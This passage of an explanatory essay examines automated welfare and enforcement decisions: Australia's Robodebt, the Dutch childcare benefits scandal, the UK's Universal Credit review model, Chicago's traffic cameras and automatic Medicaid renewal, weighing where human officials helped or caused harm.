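Averaging also contradicted the law. The Social Security Act based each fortnight's payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight, so someone with no wages in March would get help then even if she had earned well in October.

### The check that the department removed

Before Robodebt, the department already matched its data with the tax office's and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If not, the officer used legal powers to make the employer say what it had paid and when. The department might raise a debt only after these checks. Officers sometimes averaged income, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure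 was right.

Under Robodebt the department stopped making these inquiries before it demanded an explanation. It treated the employer's annual figure as true unless the recipient disproved it, for periods up to five years back. This reversed the burden of proof, because the department had previously had to show that a debt existed. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to ask a former boss for records because they had left on bad terms or would have to admit that they had been on welfare.

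Replying was hard even for people who had the documents. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to use the website, which sometimes broke down and sometimes deleted income they had already declared. Staff were supposed to test the screens on users in 2017, months after the launch. Letters for former recipients went to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped checking.

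Those who did log on could hurt their own case by answering honestly. The letter asked them to confirm the employer's name and the amount, and many did because the amount matched their income for the year. Nobody warned them that the department would then average that amount over the whole period.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could foresee that most recipients would get a debt by default. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the sums, a fault they shared with Indiana's refusal letters.

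Without the officers' work, the department could process far more cases. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. Officials had counted 866,857 discrepancies in the three tax years from 2010 to 2013 and assumed that most of them meant a debt was owed. But a discrepancy isn't an overpayment, and the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money from the worst cases in those years.

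A comparison with Sweden suggests that the matching itself was not the problem. In *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), the Australian legal scholar Terry Carney notes that case officers in the Swedish student welfare programme explained income discrepancies to students and let them correct wrong information at once. Automation was also not the only cause of the false debts. In 2015, staff in Australia ran a manual version of the scheme, and they too relied on the employer's figure when nobody replied. The rule was wrong in both versions, but automation allowed the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people.

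### Advice that officials ignored

Officials in the Department of Human Services devised the scheme and had to consult the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and the law. Social Services lawyers raised the central objection before the scheme existed, and others repeated it for five years. The dates and events below come from the overview on barnoldlaw.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
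|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers and policy staff advise that averaging may not fit the legislation | Sends Cabinet a proposal that does not mention averaging and wrongly denies any need for new legislation |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, writes to the minister about inaccurate debts | Attacks its critics in the media and obtains new in-house advice in favour of averaging |
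| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone proves nothing | Corrects those cases and continues with the rest |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Never has the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says averaged data alone cannot establish a debt | Announces in November that it will stop raising debts on averaged data alone |

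The department's new in-house advice in 2017 was that it could rely on averaged income "as a last resort", after giving a recipient the chance to supply better information. This was the best argument for the scheme, and it has some merit, because an agency can't let people keep overpayments simply by not answering letters. But the advice cited no legislation or case, and the department had not taken the obvious earlier step of asking the employer. A failure to reply also proved very little, because so many letters went to people who had moved or did not understand them.

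The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017 and asked about its legal basis. Social Services first gave him only the favourable advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the data. That was untrue, because the original plan already let recipients do this. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. For the next two years, ministers quoted him in reply to anyone who said the scheme was unlawful.

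### The harm

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". People who had declared their income correctly spent weeks looking for old payslips, and some paid debts they didn't owe because they could not disprove them. Others first heard of the debt from a debt collector. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident that there had been other such tragedies. One of the dead was Rhys Cauzzo, 28. Debt collectors had sent him six letters and called him 13 times about a A$17,000 debt that the government later reduced to zero, according to The New Daily (2023).

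It is unclear how many people owed nothing. Eureka Street, a magazine, writes that the scheme demanded money from 526,000 Australians who did not owe it. The Royal Commission, however, accepted that some recipients had been overpaid, since irregular wages are hard to declare accurately. Nobody knows how many were overpaid, or how many of those debts were worth the cost of collecting. Finding out would require each person's payslips, which the scheme was designed to operate without.

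Some of this harm was a burden shifted from compliance officers to recipients, who now had to establish when they had worked and how much they had earned without the officers' legal power to demand records. But most of the harm was new, because under the old process recipients would not have received a debt notice for a small discrepancy or one that an officer could have explained with a phone call.

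The recipients' losses did not save the public money. The department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. Ministers had hoped to save A$1.7 billion, but Eureka Street puts the net cost to the government at A$565.2 million.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". That is probably true of the number of wrong debts and the isolation of the people who received them. It applies less well to the method, because officials chose averaging and kept it when their own lawyers objected.

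### Complaints, tribunals and courts

No outside group with an interest in welfare had a say in the design of Robodebt. Those affected could object only once the letters arrived, and at first they complained through the media and their representatives. Their complaints led to a pause in January 2017 and some improvements to the website and letters, but the department kept using income averaging.

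They could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set a debt aside, but few did. Appealing required confidence and some idea of how the department had calculated the debt, which was almost impossible to find out from its paperwork. Carney estimates that the tribunal corrected 0.05 per cent of wrong robodebts.

Even a successful appeal changed only one case. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn that it had rejected averaging. If the department disagreed with a decision, it should have referred the case to Social Services, which could appeal to a higher level and might have settled the law for everyone. Instead, the department followed the tribunal's order in that case and kept averaging. One member who ruled against averaging in 2018 had relied on an article by Carney, a former member, and this prompted the request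 for advice from Clayton Utz.

The department tried the same tactic when the first recipient went to the Federal Court. In the Masterton case of 2019, government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish a debt for a woman whose income had varied. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence rather than defend the method and obtain a ruling. It found that she owed nothing and hoped this would end the case. In November 2019 a second claimant, Amato, obtained the declaration that the scheme's critics had wanted for three years. The court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

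### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

A class action began on the day the government announced the end of debts based only on averaging. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had unjustly kept. The government then cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, this meant repaying A$746 million to some 381,000 people and writing off debts of A$1.751 billion in total.

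The refunds returned people's own money. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the class action added A$112 million, mostly as interest for the time the government had held their money, and the court approved this in June 2021. The claimants' lawyers reopened that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported, and negotiated a second one worth A$548.5 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, A$475 million of this is compensation, and the rest covers legal costs and the cost of running the scheme. The court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, says the first payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and those that need an individual assessment from mid-2028.

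The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. Eligible people who did not register get nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, later extended to May for late registrations. Courts commonly require registration, and it is hard to see how lawyers could assess individual losses without hearing from people. But Robodebt had penalised people for not answering letters, and the registration requirement again made the outcome depend on whether they responded.

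The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including the former minister Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal in 2015 and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that all the investigation's hearings were private.

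The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

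The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) claims that the NACC's report also clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. But the NACC looked for corruption in particular events and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole, so its findings do not change the Royal Commission's verdict on Robodebt.

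### Safeguards that came afterwards

Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would give affected people a hearing earlier. The Commission recommended that officials consult welfare advocates before they change the social security system, and frontline staff while they are still designing a programme. It also recommended that people have a clear way to get an automated decision reviewed, that outside experts be able to inspect the rules behind it, and that debt collection normally stop while someone disputes the debt.

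Other recommendations address how officials had avoided scrutiny. Under them, proposals to Cabinet would include any legal advice on whether new legislation is needed. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions, and public servants would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations (by its own count) at least in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented those on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman. Progress on automation has been slower. In November 2026, Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported that the government had still not said when it would publish a draft of its planned framework for automated decisions.

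Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The promised saving of A$1.7 billion may have been one of those causes. It depended on keeping officials out of the process, so anyone who proposed restoring the phone call to the employer would also have had to explain where the money would come from.

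## Dutch childcare benefits: harm with officials in place

In the Netherlands, officials examined the childcare benefit claims a computer had flagged and could decide each case themselves. The tax authorities, which paid the benefit, still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The affair became public in 2018 and led the cabinet to resign in January 2021.

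The benefit covers part of the cost of registered day care for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to as much as 96 per cent for low earners. The authorities pay it in advance and calculate the final amount later, so even an honest parent may have to repay some of it. The government feared that people would exploit these advances, and from 2011 it enforced the rules more harshly.

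### How the model chose claims

In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a model that estimated how likely a new claim or renewal was to contain an error. It used several dozen risk factors and gave a claim points for each one that applied:

risk score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + … ,

where a factor is 1 if it applies to the claim and 0 if it does not. The developers had compared past claims that turned out correct with past claims that turned out incorrect, and the model went on adjusting itself in use. A new claim scored higher the more it resembled claims once classed as wrong. If officials had checked foreigners more often in earlier years, the model may have learned to do the same.

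The computer approved low-scoring claims automatically. The highest-scoring claims went to an official for manual review, and the authorities suspended the parent's payments straight away. The official could demand more evidence and label the parent a fraudster, but wasn't told why the score was high, so she couldn't tell whether it came from something relevant, such as an implausible number of childcare hours, or from something about the parent. Parents who asked which document was missing or which fact was wrong usually got no answer, like the claimants in Indiana.

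One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The Dutch government told Amnesty International in 2021 that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. But the model gave people without Dutch citizenship higher scores, which is a distinction by nationality even though it did not distinguish a Ghanaian from a German. The authorities had a legitimate reason to look at residence status, since only legal residents qualify. They could have checked this directly, without treating foreigners as more likely to get their forms wrong.

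### Debts, labels and group investigations

The largest debts came from a rule that let the authorities reclaim the entire benefit if a parent had not signed the contract with the day-care centre or had paid her share of the fees late or incompletely.

Suppose a year of day care costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent of what the parent actually spends. (The figures are invented.) She receives €10,800 and should pay the other €1,200 herself, but she pays only €1,000. Her real costs were €11,800, so

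correct benefit = 0.9 × €11,800 = €10,620,

and she has received €180 too much. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €10,800, sixty times as much. A high earner who made the same mistake and whose benefit covered a third of the cost would owe about €4,000. The rule therefore hit poorer families hardest, because they had received more.

A second rule made such debts harder to repay. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000 in total, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authorities also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence". They did this without checking what the parent had intended, and the parent lost the right to pay in instalments. According to Amnesty International's summary, the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 found that the authorities used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands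 of requests for payment plans more quickly. An agency can evidently stop judging individual cases even when no self-learning model is involved.

Officials also chose by hand which people to investigate. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, so at least 5,897 people came under suspicion because of their nationality. In other searches, they looked for shared nationality, family ties or living conditions as signs of organised fraud. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right.

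Parents who appealed got little help from the courts. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. The 2020 committee concluded that the statute had not required such severity and that the administrative courts had helped keep it in place. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax news site, the committee also found that efforts to combat fraud had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

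### Would a human decider have prevented it?

The harm cannot be divided into exact shares because the compensation figures do not separate parents selected by the model from those selected by officials. But each step had a different effect. The strict reading of the law determined the size of the debts. The model and the nationality searches determined who came under scrutiny. Officials turned small errors into accusations of fraud and refused to explain them, and the courts let this continue for years.

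The law, or the way the authorities and courts read it, probably did the most damage. Without the all-or-nothing rule, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would still have gone without payments during the check, but she would rarely have owed tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International, whose report is mainly about the model, describe it as a small but important part of the scandal. The criteria by which the government now recognises victims also point to the later steps. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs that the authorities were biased against an individual parent:

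- They stopped the benefit without assessing the case individually.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it again.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five concern what the authorities did with a claim, and none depends on how they had chosen it.

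Having an official make the decision was therefore not enough to prevent the harm. Some officials may have deferred to the high score, a tendency that researchers have since tested in experiments, but an official who ignored the score would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. To prevent the large debts, she would have needed to know why the claim had been sent to her, be able to ring the parent about a missing signature, and be allowed to reclaim €180 instead of €10,800. Removing the model and letting officials choose the cases might not have helped either, given how they chose the 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

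Parents were not heard in time to prevent any of this harm. The tax authorities did not assess the model's risks to human rights before using it. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies, including the National Ombudsman and the Court of Audit, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. Ministers took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem.

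### Recognition and compensation by 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the official progress report by Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of compensation (*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Recognised parents get back what the authorities wrongly reclaimed, plus 25 per cent of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year that the problem lasted. The minimum payment is €30,000 and the average is about €40,400. Roughly three in five received no more than the minimum.

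About 14,740 of the recognised parents, a third of the total, had failed a quick first test and succeeded only in the full assessment, where a personal case handler goes through each year of the file with the parent and writes down the parent's own account. Both stages involved people and served the same generous scheme, so the difference probably lies in the extra time, the extra information and the parent's chance to speak. This is some evidence that a human decider can help under those conditions.

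The number of people the state wronged is disputed. In October 2025 the compensation agency found old records of which letters the tax authorities had sent to whom. They suggested that many recognised parents had received reminders and not replied. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper NRC concluded that at least 20,000 people had received compensation without being real victims. Palmen rejects this. She told parliament that the records show only that someone sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded. Her objection is fair, as Robodebt's letters to old addresses show. But she has ruled out reassessing anyone, because that would delay the operation and prolong parents' uncertainty. The figure of 43,753 is therefore a count of recognised claims, and nobody is likely to establish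 how far it differs from the number of people the authorities harmed.

Compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job, has progressed much less. By 1 June 2026 parents had filed more than 20,000 such claims, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government statement from March, reported that 3,300 parents had been compensated. Another 9,000 were waiting for a committee that calculates actual losses, and the committee would have needed 15 more years to reach them all. The government has asked them to use one of two faster routes that pay standard amounts instead. A parent who wants an exact calculation must show that the reclaimed benefit caused the loss, which may be hard a decade later.

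The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that runs one of the two routes was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In June the Council of State ruled that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen conceded that the compensation system had not complied with the law because it could not handle so many people in time.

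### Selection harm

An agency can treat people unfairly even if it decides every case correctly. Selection harm is the burden an investigation places on the people selected for it, whatever the result. It is unfair when it falls more heavily on one group for no good reason.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 claimants, A and B, each include 50 people who were overpaid. An agency flags 60 people in A, 30 of whom were overpaid, and 240 in B, 40 of whom were overpaid. Skilled investigators then decide all 300 cases correctly, so nobody wrongly loses money.

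| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 50 | 50 |
| Claimants flagged | 60 | 240 |
| Flagged although paid correctly | 30 | 200 |
| Share of correctly paid claimants flagged | 3% | 21% |
| Share of reviews that find an overpayment | 50% | 17% |

An innocent person in group B is nearly seven times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person in group A. An audit of the final decisions would find no errors, because the investigators made none. To find the unfairness, an auditor would have to compare the last two rows. The low share of successful reviews in group B suggests that the agency flags people in that group on weaker grounds. The unfairness can also reinforce itself. The agency's records now show 40 overpayments in group B and 30 in group A, although the true numbers are equal, so a model trained on those records would rate group B as riskier. Amsterdam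 later tried to build a model without this kind of imbalance for welfare applications.

Fortune (2024) describes a Danish model that used claimants' nationality to help find people who had moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Amnesty reported that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of the model turned out not to be fraud.

### Britain's test on Universal Credit

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began testing a machine learning model on live claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The model helps choose claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always make the decision. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said existing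 equality standards would apply and that it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

The department has good reason to look for errors. It overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, or 3.3 per cent of its benefit spending, according to a parliamentary committee's statement in Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. It credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion so far. Claimants can benefit too, since an error found early leaves them with a smaller debt.

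Only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that the group estimates more than a million reviews a year, and that claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, often including documents that are several years old. At one million reviews, about 790,000 people a year would be reviewed although their payments were correct.

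That figure is also the best argument for the new model. If better selection doubled the share of reviews that find an error to 42 per cent, the department could find the same 210,000 errors with 500,000 reviews, and only 290,000 correctly paid people would have to prove their case. But the department might equally keep doing a million reviews and look for more errors. Even if the model reduces the number of claimants reviewed overall, it can still concentrate the remaining reviews on particular groups.

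The department's earlier models give some reason to worry about this. Since 2021 it has used machine learning to look for fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In February 2024 it analysed the system's fairness and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the system referred for investigation and in the outcomes, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department did not test for differences by race or sex. The Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

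The department replied that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a human always makes the decision. That addresses the fear that a computer will wrongly stop someone's benefit, but not the complaint about selection, because the official enters only after the model has chosen whom to investigate. The department has a better argument about disability and age, where it expected some difference because these groups are linked to higher Universal Credit payments. A difference in referrals may be justified if one group's claims contain more errors. But the department blacked out the details, so outsiders cannot tell which age groups the system flagged too often, or whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly flagged.

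It also says that some of the new model's criteria must stay secret to protect the benefit system. That may be reasonable, since fraudsters who knew the criteria could avoid triggering them. Without revealing the criteria, it could still publish how often the model selects people from each group for review, how many of those reviews find an error, and, for comparison, the error rate in a random sample of claims.

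The department can also make a review less harmful without changing who is selected. Stevens reports in *Risky business* that, in an earlier exercise, the department suspended people's benefits for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk, and that one member of parliament heard from 29 affected constituents. The department has since stopped pausing Universal Credit claims while officials check the cases its algorithm flags, but only after people had been harmed and had complained. A senior official told MPs that the change followed "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

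For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. A sample this small can show what a review is like, but not how often it causes hardship. Meers, who works with the Administrative Fairness Lab, says most people under review will turn out to have been paid correctly but will face weeks of stress and the threat of losing their income. The group wants the department to review nobody more than once a year, explain better why it is checking a claim and ask for fewer documents. These changes are becoming more urgent because the government has extended the reviews to 2031 and to Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes (PublicTechnology, 2025).

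## Traffic cameras and automatic Medicaid renewal: when removing the official helped

A police officer on traffic duty chooses which cars to stop, whereas a speed camera records every car that passes it too fast. Cameras remove the kind of choice Dutch officials made when they investigated every Ghanaian applicant. In the US, states can renew people's Medicaid from data they already hold, without asking them to fill in a form. These two cases, along with studies that compare algorithms with judges, are some of the best evidence for taking officials out of public decisions.

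A camera ticket is not strictly an automated decision. The camera replaces the officer who picks out a car and walks up to its window, but a person still reviews the evidence. Illinois law requires this for every event that triggers a camera, according to Sutton and Tilahun (2022) in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study for the city of Chicago. A private contractor looks at the images first, and the city's finance department makes the final decision. In 2019 they judged only 31 per cent of red-light events and 28 per cent of speed events to be enforceable violations.

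### Camera tickets and police stops in Chicago

In *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) estimated the racial makeup of drivers on each road in Chicago. Studies of racial bias in traffic stops have often compared stopped drivers with nearby residents, which can mislead because many drivers are only passing through.

The researchers used data from Replica, a company that models travel from mobile phone locations. Its model covered 46 million trips in the Chicago area on a typical day in 2020, before the pandemic (Dean, 2024, *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*). The model produced a "synthetic" population of simulated travellers whose movements and racial make-up should match those of real travellers. The researchers then compared the drivers on each road with nearly 650,000 police stops and more than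 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras, all from 2019.

| | Share of drivers on the road | Share of camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black drivers, where half of drivers are Black | 50% | 54% | About 70% |
| White drivers, where half of drivers are white | 50% | Just under 50% | Under 20% |

On a road where half of drivers are Black, Black drivers received 70% of police stops and 54% of camera tickets. Because the two groups use the road equally, the ratio of their shares gives their relative risk. Black drivers were 2.3 times as likely as other drivers to be stopped by police (70 ÷ 30), but only 1.2 times as likely to be ticketed by a camera (54 ÷ 46). The comparison is road by road, so heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods cannot explain the difference.

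The figure for police stops is more reliable than the one for camera tickets. As the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains, police reports include the driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers had to infer it from the census tract (a small statistical area) to which the city mailed the ticket. This method would miss any disparity within a racially mixed tract if Black residents received more than their share of its tickets. The researchers also don't know why cameras ticketed Black drivers slightly more than expected. Tilahun, who worked on both this study and the one for the city, suggests that a factor they did not examine, such as drivers' ages, may be responsible.

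A sceptic could also object that police and cameras look for different offences. Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, reports that over half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment, and poorer drivers may be more likely to have a broken light. Xu and colleagues describe their results in terms of moving violations, which are closer to what a camera records, but they had to assume that racial differences in offending are similar for camera and other traffic violations. If that assumption holds, differences in offending cannot alone explain the pattern of stops, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024).

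Data on individual drivers' speeds make that assumption unnecessary. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, summarises a study that combined location data from drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft with records of their race and speeding tickets. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. This gap is smaller than the one in Chicago's stops, but it is stronger evidence that officers treat the same behaviour differently depending on the driver's race.

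The size of the problem also varies between cities. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compares speeding stops in ten US cities with how fast people drove there. On average, police in areas with fewer white residents made more stops than driving behaviour would predict. In Houston the pattern was reversed. Replacing officers with cameras may therefore remove less bias in some cities than it might in Chicago.

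Chicago has not replaced police stops with cameras. Levinson reports that stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to over 570,000 in 2023, while the cameras were running. The Chicago study shows that cameras select drivers more evenly than officers do, but Black drivers have had to deal with both. To remove the harm of biased stops, which occasionally turn violent, the police would have to make fewer of them. Levinson suggests also automating the enforcement of number plate and registration rules, which would remove a major reason for stopping cars.

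### Why Black neighbourhoods still get more tickets

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, analysed 3.1 million camera tickets that Chicago residents received from 2015 to 2019. Majority-Black postal districts had 27 per cent of the city's households but received 38 per cent of the tickets. Households there received about four tickets each over the five years, compared with fewer than two in majority-white districts. In 2020, when more white residents could work from home, the ratio grew to more than three to one.

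These figures seem to contradict the finding that cameras are nearly even-handed, but they answer a different question. Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the drivers on a particular road, while ProPublica compared them with the households in a district. The two are linked by a simple relation:

tickets per household = times a household passes a camera × chance of a ticket each time.

Suppose the average household in one neighbourhood passes a traffic camera 400 times a year, the average household in another passes one 800 times, and one pass in 2,000 leads to a ticket. With these invented figures, the first household gets 0.2 tickets a year and the second gets 0.4, although the cameras apply the same rule to both. If the second neighbourhood's cameras are also on roads that encourage speeding, where one pass in 1,000 leads to a ticket, its households average 0.8 tickets a year. Visitors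 from the first neighbourhood would face the same risk each time they passed those cameras, but they would drive there less often.

Sutton and Tilahun found that cameras in majority-Black areas did not issue significantly more tickets per passing vehicle than cameras in areas they classed as "majority White/Other", after accounting for traffic and each camera's surroundings. But when they traced the tickets to the owners' addresses, households in majority-Black areas had received more, even after adjustments for household size, jobs and nearby cameras. They suspect that residents' travel explains the remaining difference, but they had no data on how far or where people drove. ProPublica cites a regional study in which Black residents had longer commutes, and a transport planner who says people must drive further for groceries where there are few shops.

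Officials decide where the cameras go. Chicago says it ranks possible sites for speed cameras mainly by their crash records, which is reasonable. Cameras are spread fairly evenly across Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but red-light cameras in majority-Black areas were more likely to be near a freeway. About 21 per cent of them were within 350 feet of one, twice the share in majority-white and other areas. Red-light cameras that close to a freeway made up 13 per cent of the total but issued 32 per cent of the red-light tickets.

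The road matters as well. In 2020, a speed camera on West 127th Street, a four-lane road beside a steel plant in a majority-Black neighbourhood, issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. A camera on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, issued five. Both roads have a limit of 30 miles per hour, but Montrose Avenue has two lanes, a pedestrian island and painted crossings that make drivers slow down. These are extreme cases, and Streetsblog Chicago's *Road width isn't to blame for Chicago's racial disparities* (2022) rejects width as the explanation. Sutton and Tilahun did not test width for speed cameras, but they found fewer tickets where the population or the road network was denser, and Chicago's Black neighbourhoods are much less dense than its white ones.

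Cameras partly shift the source of harm from which drivers officers stop to where cameras are placed and how streets are designed. Decades of decisions about where to build expressways and crossings can still affect who gets a camera ticket, even though an officer's prejudice can't. Levinson's claim that cameras "don't have racial bias" fairly describes what happens at a given camera, but it doesn't describe the whole programme.

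### Flat fines and late penalties

Running a red light costs $100, which is 0.5 per cent of an annual income of $20,000 and 0.1 per cent of an income of $100,000. Late penalties widen the difference. According to ProPublica, a $100 ticket can grow to $244. Sutton and Tilahun found that residents of low-income areas incurred extra fees on 46 per cent of their tickets, compared with 17 per cent in upper-income areas. If every late ticket reached the maximum, the average charge on a $100 ticket would be

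- low-income areas: $100 + 0.46 × $144 = $166
- upper-income areas: $100 + 0.17 × $144 = $124.

Rodney Perry, a 28-year-old who had left his job to start a business, received 11 camera tickets in 2021 and owed more than $700 with penalties. The city clamped his car, and he had to borrow from his sister to get it back. Perry accepts responsibility for the tickets, but five of them were for driving 6 or 7 miles per hour over the limit, which would not have led to a ticket before the city lowered the threshold in March 2021.

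By then officials knew about the racial gap, because Sutton and Tilahun had shown them early results in April 2020. The mayor's policy chief defended the change by pointing to a sharp rise in traffic deaths. His argument has some support, since Sutton and Tilahun estimate that speed cameras prevented 204 injury crashes at 101 sites over three years, a 12 per cent reduction from the number expected without cameras. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so they may also have the most to gain from safer roads. But these safety benefits do not justify the late penalties, which fall on people who can't pay quickly, however dangerously they drove.

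Residents had raised the problem while the cameras were operating. At a meeting in September 2017, a group including Olatunji Oboi Reed, who runs the transport campaign group Equiticity, asked city officials to find and eliminate any racial disparities in ticketing. Reed says the city never committed to doing so. The city later commissioned Sutton and Tilahun's full study and announced a trial that would halve fines and forgive some debts for low-income residents, but neither measure changed where the cameras were.

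### Renewing Medicaid without forms

In an ex parte renewal, the state checks data it already has, such as wage records, before asking a Medicaid recipient for proof that she still qualifies. If the data confirm that she does, the state renews her coverage without her having to do anything. If they don't, it sends her a form, and she may lose her coverage if she doesn't return it. Officials call that loss a procedural termination because the state has not found her ineligible.

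Suppose 10,000 people are due for renewal, 9,000 of them still qualify, and one in five of those who receive a form fails to return it in time. If everyone gets a form, 1,800 eligible people lose coverage. If the data confirm 6,000 of the eligible people, only the other 3,000 need forms and 600 lose coverage. Automatic renewal therefore keeps 1,200 eligible people insured. It may also renew some people who no longer qualify, because the wage records are out of date, and this costs public money.

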